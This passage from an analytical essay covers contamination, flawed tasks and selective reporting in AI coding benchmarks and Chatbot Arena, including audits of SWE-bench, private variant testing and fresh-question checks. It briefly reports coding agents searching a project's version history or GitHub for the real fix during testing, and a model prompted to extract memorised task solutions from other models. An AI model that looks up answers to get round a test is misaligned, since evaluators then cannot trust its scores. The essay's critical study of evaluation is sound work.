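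In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One such task comes from a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other flaws.

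These percentages amount to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported 59.4% as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. That share would have capped scores at about 41%, roughly half the best score already achieved.

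OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved them reliably, few are likely to have tests that reject correct work. Some could have tests so lenient that they accept a bad fix, but auditing tasks that a model fails is a poor way to find such tests. The 83.6% figure therefore accounts only for flaws that lower scores.

When the leading models are this close to 83.6%, the flawed tasks can decide the ranking. If two models solve nearly all of the 418 remaining tasks, the one that passes more of the 82 flawed ones will rank first, and it may have passed them for reasons that have little to do with programming skill.

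### How exposure helps with a flawed test

A model can sometimes pass a flawed test by guessing an obvious function name, but it is much more likely to pass if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

One of them concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had information from Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

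A model that doesn't know the missing detail almost never passes a task like this, so nearly every remembered answer raises its score. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the effect of contamination on GPT-5.2's score could be smaller or larger. The model may have worked out some of the missing details from the surrounding code, and exposure may also have helped it on tasks without flaws.

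Removing the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented the Django case, because release notes are ordinary documentation. A programmer who uses Django every day might also know about `edit_only`. This knowledge is useful to a customer, but in the test it lets a model meet an unstated requirement, while an equally skilled model that had not learned this detail would fail.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified over five runs, about ten points above the supposed limit. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had found no flaw, it must have passed 51 or 52 of the 82 flawed ones in an average run. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and doubted that 93.9% was possible.

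Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. At Anthropic's reference setting, the screening described earlier removed 8 to 15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. This reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before screening, the lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Anthropic did find signs of memorisation, though. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions in the developers' fix. When Anthropic restored the suspect tasks to the score, the older models' results fell, but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have memorised some of the harder tasks. The screening could also miss a model that has memorised only the name a test requires and writes the rest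 of the code itself.

### Questioning three companies' models

To find out whether other companies' models had also seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the developers' fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details and could change the instructions, reword its questions or write the beginning of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the examples they published.

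Gemini 3 Flash needed the least help. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, it produced a close version of the task description and the developers' code change, including the line numbers. It could hardly have done this without having seen the material.

GPT-5.2-Chat received an identifier and a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It replied with the two lines that the developers had added, including a check for a missing password, which was not in the hint. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but the model labelled its answer approximate and placed the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. The answer is good evidence that the model had been exposed to the fix, though it had not memorised it perfectly.

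The published example from Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. GPT-5 named a task from the astronomy library Astropy and described the change. Opus correctly gave the file and function, quoted a comment word for word and reproduced the four lines of code that the fix removed. But those lines were in Astropy before the fix, and a model attempting the task receives them with the rest of the code. Opus had clearly learned part of Astropy's source code, but it could have done so without seeing the solution.

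OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not publish how much more likely, or how many tasks showed strong contamination for each model. Its claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its tasks therefore goes further than the evidence it released. The evidence also does not show intent, because the fixes are in popular public projects and could have entered the training data unintentionally.

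### Eight months of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had prompted the models about these tasks in the same way and found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five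 engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

The flaws do not all lower scores, so they do not necessarily limit an honest score to 70%. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions can make good work fail. Other tasks have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged such inadequate tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

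A model that solved all 482 tasks the engineers did not judge broken, plus those 69 broken ones, would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, it would have to pass at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks. A model that did so might have remembered the answers, inferred the unstated requirements or guessed well. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. Some flaws raise scores and others lower them, so readers cannot correct a published result by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

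Models could also find answers during the test. The Center for AI Safety collected records of agents searching a project's version history for the later fix or looking up the repaired code on GitHub. It then hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test.

The developers reported scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran every model in the same harness, the order reversed, with Opus 4.6 scoring 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scoring 50.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness, which was still below Opus 4.6's score in the shared harness.

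### What the companies put in their footnotes

Both companies had mentioned memorisation months before the July audit. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, its announcement of an April 2026 model, that its memorisation screens "flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. It added that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without those problems, but the footnote does not give their number or the score without them. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz objected that Anthropic had reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro anyway.

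A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed that 64.3% beside GPT-5.5's 58.6%, with an asterisk next to the benchmark's name. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, quotes the note: "labs have noted evidence of memorization." The warning was fair, but the placement of the results also helped OpenAI's own model. The main table at the top of the announcement left out SWE-Bench Pro and began with Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 82.7% to 69.4%, and an internal coding test called Expert-SWE. The only other model with a score on the internal test was GPT-5.5's predecessor, as heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* pointed out.

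### Did OpenAI's timing serve its interests?

The Decoder had suggested in February that OpenAI might gain by discrediting a contaminated test, since contamination can make rivals, especially open models, look better. The suspicion grew in July. An article on the Chinese news portal Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), describes complaints that OpenAI rejected SWE-Bench Pro just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. Critics accused OpenAI of treating the benchmark as an authority while it was winning and blaming the questions once it lost.

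The timing is weak evidence for this. OpenAI was already behind on SWE-Bench Pro in April, when Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. Organising five reviews of each of 286 tasks also takes time, so OpenAI had probably begun the audit before Grok 4.5's result appeared, though it could still have chosen a convenient moment to publish.

Anyone can inspect the individual flaws, for example by checking that the pylint tests load `get_annotation` by name. The totals are much harder to check because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit. In 2024, by contrast, it had released the developers' ratings for every task they reviewed.

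### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to disclose:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

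The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which nobody outside can check at present.

If OpenAI released a list of the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, any company could report separate scores for those tasks and the other 418. The score on the 418 would be the most useful to a buyer. A model that did unusually well on the flawed tasks, compared with rivals that matched it on the rest, would deserve a closer look. A lead that held up on the 418 would be more convincing, although some of those tasks may also have leaked.

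Publishing the hidden requirements has a drawback, because a list of the function names that tests expect would be excellent training material. The second score would need only a list of task identifiers, so auditors could keep the explanations private. An audit trail would also do little about training on similar tasks, which can raise scores on both clean and flawed tasks.

### What developers use instead

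No single benchmark had taken over by December 2026. According to the Sina article, some developers had moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE by July. The major launches in September, described earlier, all included DeepSWE results, and several companies also reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The data company Datacurve introduced DeepSWE in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve argues that models have already seen the solutions to tasks in the SWE-bench family, because the tasks come from public GitHub history, and that most of the tasks are too small. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro require an average of only 120 added lines of code across five files.

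Terminal-Bench also needed fixes. Anthropic found that some tasks in version 2.0 were ambiguous and some time limits were too tight. When it applied the fixes planned for version 2.1 and extended the time limit to four hours, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%.

In Meta's ProgramBench, also from May 2026, the model receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs are open-source, so models may have been trained on the original code. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a separate set of 50 tasks in the same style, with extra checks for duplicate tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat.

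In its July audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks with tasks that experienced programmers write to test models, rather than tasks taken from old pull requests. Other developers have turned to code that was never public. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), from Specific Labs, describes a benchmark built from private code that the company licensed from businesses, with tasks involving work such as billing and tax calculations. The best result in September was 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness. Leaked solutions are much less likely to affect that score, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one faulty task could shift a model's result by up to ten percentage points.

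## Private testing and unequal data on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor to the website types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Because there is no answer key to leak, a model cannot memorise the answers, but its developer can test many variants in private, train on the requests that visitors send and adjust the model to voters' tastes.

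### From votes to ratings

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. Each model i has a strength β_i, and the probability that visitors prefer i to j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The site then stretches them onto a scale like the one for chess players, where a model with rating R_i beats one with rating R_j with probability

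1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

If a model wins 266 of its 437 battles against another, the odds are 266 to 171, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 77 points. Smaller gaps give the higher-rated model only a slight advantage in any single battle. A model that leads by 17 points should win 52.4% of the time, and one that leads by 38 points about 55%.

The standard error of a model's score shrinks as votes accumulate. Against opponents of similar strength, it is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

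Bradley-Terry ratings rest on assumptions about where the votes come from. Sampling must be unbiased, which means the battles counted are a fair sample of how the model performs and not a selection of favourable ones. The comparisons must also form a connected network. Two models can be compared without meeting if they have faced common opponents, but however the models are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one battle against the other. Otherwise the formula has no finite solution. Indirect comparisons also require the kinds of request to stay much the same over time.

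### Testing variants in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argue that the Arena violated these assumptions in ways that benefited a few large companies. They analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, according to a summary on the website of the AI company Cohere.

The Arena's public data left out private tests, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they started 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. In the month before Meta released Llama 4, they found 27 private variants that identified themselves as Meta's, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. They found ten from Google and one from the startup Reka. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, and 14 models gave no usable answer. Meta was also preparing for a launch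 during this period, which probably made it look more unusual than it would have over a whole year.

A developer could publish the score of the variant it released and keep the other scores private. To test how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the two intervals overlap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

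The result therefore does not reveal a fault in the rating formula, but noise of this size is enough for a developer to raise its score by testing several variants and choosing the highest-scoring one. With standard errors of 11 points, choosing the better of two identical copies adds 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 adds about 22. The copies' errors are mostly independent, unlike those of variants tested on the same fixed benchmark, because different visitors send each copy different requests.

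The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, though some of its lead would likely disappear in a retest.

### Who gets the battles and the data

The Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of sampled battles, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. More battles make a model's rating more precise, but not higher. They also give its developer more data, which may be the greater advantage. A company that serves its model through its own systems receives every request visitors send to the model, while a developer whose model runs on another firm's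 servers could ask the Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the two leading providers, OpenAI and Google, received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the Arena's data, while the 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Private tests widen such differences because each variant collects its own requests. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

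Old requests help a developer prepare for new ones because some are repeated. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, or 9% if near-duplicates are included.

The Arena also retired models without announcing it. Its public code listed 47 retired models, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. The Arena retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. This difference is fairly small given the paper's emphasis on it.

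Retiring models can distort a ranking if visitors' requests later change, as they did on the Arena, where the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The researchers simulated the effect with four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 battles. Model B usually beat model D on the first kind of task and usually lost to it on the second, which became more common halfway through. When D stayed in, its later wins counted. When D retired at the halfway point, the order of the four models changed, with A and D ranked too low and B and C too high. In another simulation, of seven models, the ratings recovered the true order when every pair could meet but misplaced four of the models when the network of battles was sparse. The simulations show that these distortions are possible, but they don't estimate the error in the real leaderboard.

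### Training on visitors' requests

Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra data would help a developer. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, varying only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o chose the better answer to each request.

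| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may reflect overfitting.

MMLU is a poor way to settle that question. Practice in answering chat requests is unlikely to teach a model more law or chemistry, so the model could get better at conversation while its MMLU score stays flat. If Arena visitors prefer the model's new answers, it serves them better, along with other people who ask similar things in similar ways.

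The gain may matter less to business customers, because Arena visitors are not typical users. Many are developers, who like to send puzzles and math problems. The site also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A better experiment would test the three copies on requests from people who have never used the Arena, such as a company's staff. If the copy with the most Arena data also did best on those requests, it would have learned something general about answering people well.

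### The operators' reply

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, responded within days in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena welcomed some of the paper's recommendations but disputed most of its findings.

Chatbot Arena's operators objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a model's score. The figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of the scores, and a different choice could have produced almost any gain. The early version of the paper was also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS includes no such figure.

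LMArena estimated that picking the best result from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each adds around 11 points to a model's score. This is plausible, since picking the highest scorer among 50 equally good variants should add about 14 points when the standard error is 6.3. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the same choice would add about 25 points. Models ranked near the two copies of Aya Vision were roughly four points apart, so 25 points would have moved a model up about six places.

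The operators added that the bias fades as new votes come in, which is true of the part that comes from luck. If a variant has a lucky lead of 22 points after 1,000 private votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce it to about 7 points, or to zero if the Arena discards the private ones. But a company can announce its rank on launch day, before the new votes arrive. New votes also don't remove any advantage gained by choosing the variant that best suits Arena voters. LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is fair if customers' tastes resemble the voters'.

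The operators reported scores of 1069 and 1054 for the identical copies and noted that this difference is within the expected noise. They are right, but this does not answer the argument about selection, which depends on noise.

Chatbot Arena's operators also denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. They said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers also counted more private variants from Cohere than from either company, although Cohere entered four of its variants for the study and had never tested privately before. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

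It is harder to establish whether all developers knew about the option. The operators pointed to a policy from March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does have a section on unreleased models. But they also promised to state explicitly in a future version that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old text was unclear on this point.

The researchers and LMArena also disagreed about the share of open models, largely because they defined "open" differently. The researchers had put the share of open-source models at 8.8%, and LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

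The operators were right that the training experiment did not take place on the Arena. It used ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests, and no human judged the answers. The published abstract now attributes the gain to ArenaHard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation across many ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

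LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This explains the unequal sampling, but the developers of those models still had an advantage in data.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere sells language models that compete with those of Google, OpenAI and Meta, and would benefit from a larger share of battles and data. Its research arm worked on the paper with academics from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and the University of Washington. The Arena's reputation, and later its business, depended on trust in its rankings. The two sides disagree less about the central facts than their language suggests, because the Arena's operators did not deny that Meta had tested many variants or that developers could keep the results private.

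### Llama 4 Maverick and the pull of style

The dispute followed an episode in April 2025, when Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on the leaderboard. This model was not the version of Maverick that people could download.

In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the operators blamed Meta for not making this clearer. They wrote that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles for inspection, added the downloadable version to the Arena and promised to tighten their rules.

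The experimental model's rank was a poor guide to the performance of the model customers would get. Voters may well have preferred the experimental model's answers, and the statement contains no accusation that Meta manipulated votes.

A model tuned for human preference can win votes with its presentation as well as its substance, for instance by writing longer answers or using more headings and lists. The Arena's correction, called style control, adds measurements of style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the logarithm of the odds that model i beats model j becomes

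β_i − β_j + γ × (style of i's answer − style of j's answer)

where γ measures how strongly voters respond to the difference in style. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes at greater length and wins 60% of the votes for that reason alone. The ordinary formula would put it 70 points ahead. With the correction, the term for length can account for those wins, and the two models come out level.

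The correction for style can separate style from strength only if the same model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If one model always wrote long answers and the other always wrote short ones, their battles alone could not show whether length or strength had won the votes. The correction may also remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. And it cannot correct for unmeasured qualities, such as flattery.

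The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on web searches differently from votes on ordinary chat. They returned the search leaderboard to the plain formula while they studied the difference.

Votes can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the answer. In 2026, the Arena began interrupting a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats with a battle between two models. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, the operators added a term for each bias to the formula, as they had for style.

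### What the Arena changed

The operators began tightening the data processing in July 2025. They limited the influence of very common requests, which removed about 10% of votes, and discarded conversations in which visitors tried to make a model reveal its name. In September they began removing the votes of people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. They also gave more weight to battles involving models that had appeared less often. This widened the margins of error, so more models now tie.

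The rules on private testing changed less. Cohere published five recommendations with the paper, and these can be compared with Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make every submission final and disclose all attempts | Developers receive the results of private tests privately and can withdraw an unreleased model |
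| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, subject to the system's capacity |
| Retire the weakest 30% within each category of model | Arena reserves the right to retire models, for example when a newer version exists |
| Give more battles to pairs whose order is uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
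| List every model removed | A public list records all retired models |

The Arena fully adopted only the last recommendation as a rule. However, once the test of a public model has begun, its developer can no longer stop it, and the Arena will publish the score.

The Arena's main safeguard against lucky variants is to mark a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The score stays preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This is stricter than the rule LMArena adopted in 2025, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the policy does not specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the private votes continue to count. The Arena can choose to exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

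The policy also addresses the problem Maverick exposed. A developer may now put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena states that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Weighting can correct for unequal numbers of battles, but not for a retired model's lack of battles on current requests or for developers' unequal access to data. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the models' developers, after removing personal information, to help them improve the models.

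The Arena's operators also run Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 and ranks AI agents by signs of success in real work sessions instead of by votes for the better answer. These signs include whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. In September the operators replaced the original score for responding to corrections because it gave a model no credit for getting things right the first time. In October they replaced a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands because it left out agents that made no mistakes. Many models then changed position.

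### A business that tests its customers

The Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories whose models it ranks. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, up from $30 million in January. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the financial news site HedgeCo (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

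Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies that want to rank highly and could lose them by limiting private tests. There is no evidence that a customer has bought a better rating. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, but they can't see how many variants a company tried first because the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose the number. If the leaderboard showed that number beside each new model's score, along with how many votes each variant received, readers could estimate how much of a lead was likely to be luck.

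## What happens to scores and rankings on fresh and private tests

Fresh questions are a good check on how much of a model's standing reflects capability, because a developer cannot train a model to memorise questions that do not exist yet, or choose the variant that does best on them. Scores may fall on these questions, the order of the models may change, or both. But practice on a format also helps with new questions in the same format, so hillclimbing may still account for part of a score that does not fall.

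### Remaking the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they collected photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and asked crowd workers to pick those showing a given object. The new test had 10,000 images, enough to limit the effect of chance to about one percentage point either way.

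Every model's accuracy fell. On ImageNet the drop was 11 to 14 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years. The models' ranking hardly changed. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, almost level with the new leader. AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

If years of competition had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. They lost slightly less than the others. The results lay close to a straight line:

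new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A one-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it became 1.7 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score equally, but that would not have affected the ranking.

### Harder questions or inflated scores

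Small choices in building a test can make it much harder or easier. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed in the share of crowd workers who had picked each photo as an example of its object. That share averaged 71% for photos in the original test. In the first new version it averaged 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the second it averaged 85%, and scores were 3.2 points lower. In the third it averaged 93%, and scores were 2.1 points higher. The version that matched the original best on this measure therefore gave the largest drop.

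Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and preserve the order. Suppose that a model has skill s and that the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's expected accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. On a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1, models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 would score 85.6% and 76.0%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. Both have lost about ten points or more, the order is the same, and the better model has lost less.

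If contamination affects only some models, their scores should fall further than the others' on new questions, and they should drop in the rankings. To attribute a drop in scores to contamination, researchers need to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, or that comparable models' scores fell less.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the first of these methods to language models. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They took several steps to match the difficulty:

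- Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote a new one that needed as many.
- Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded those on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 survived this check and a quality audit.
- The team dropped another 170 problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.
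- When people had to find the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data was older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The models whose scores fell most did 8 points worse on the new problems, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. (Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a drop of up to 13% from this work, but the GSM1k paper gives 8%.) Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. Gemini, GPT and Claude models did about as well on both, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models fell substantially, so their leaderboard positions had been too high.

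Memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. But even models with inflated scores could reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times its size.

The leading models' scores may not have fallen because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the company's only model whose score did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

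The comparison is too imprecise to detect small differences. For a model that scores about 80% on both tests, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. A model with no measured drop could therefore still have a GSM8K score inflated by up to 3 points, which could move it up several places among models with similar scores.

### Questions with dates

Testers can also get fresh questions by using only those released after a model's training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a benchmark of dated programming contest problems that makes this possible. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o also did worse on problems released after its training data ended in November 2023. These are monthly scores for individual models, so they are better evidence that scores are inflated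 than that models are ranked in the wrong order.

A drop in scores after the training cutoff does not prove contamination, though. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions, using only events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less useful for predicting later events. In programming contests, scores may also drop because the later problems are harder.

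Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a control model that cannot have seen any of the questions:

inflation = (drop in the tested model's score) − (drop in the control's score)

Suppose a model scores 15 points lower on problems published after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. Suppose also that an older model, trained before any of the problems appeared, scores 9 points lower on the later ones. Subtracting the older model's drop leaves 6 points attributable to contamination. This method assumes that harder or more recent questions affect both models equally. If the older model fails nearly every problem, its score can't drop much, so the method would overestimate contamination. Using methods of this kind, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose raw scores had suggested it.

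Tests made of dated problems also become less useful against contamination as newer models are trained. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses a release of LiveCodeBench whose latest problems are from April 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 could have seen any of those problems in training, as with any other public benchmark.

### Fresh repairs for coding agents

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to software repair. Its automated system collects recent issues and fixes from GitHub, works out how to install each project, and checks that the project's tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Every model runs five times in the same simple harness. The researchers compared seven open models' results on SWE-bench Verified with their results on tasks from March and April 2025.

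| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | −18.4 |
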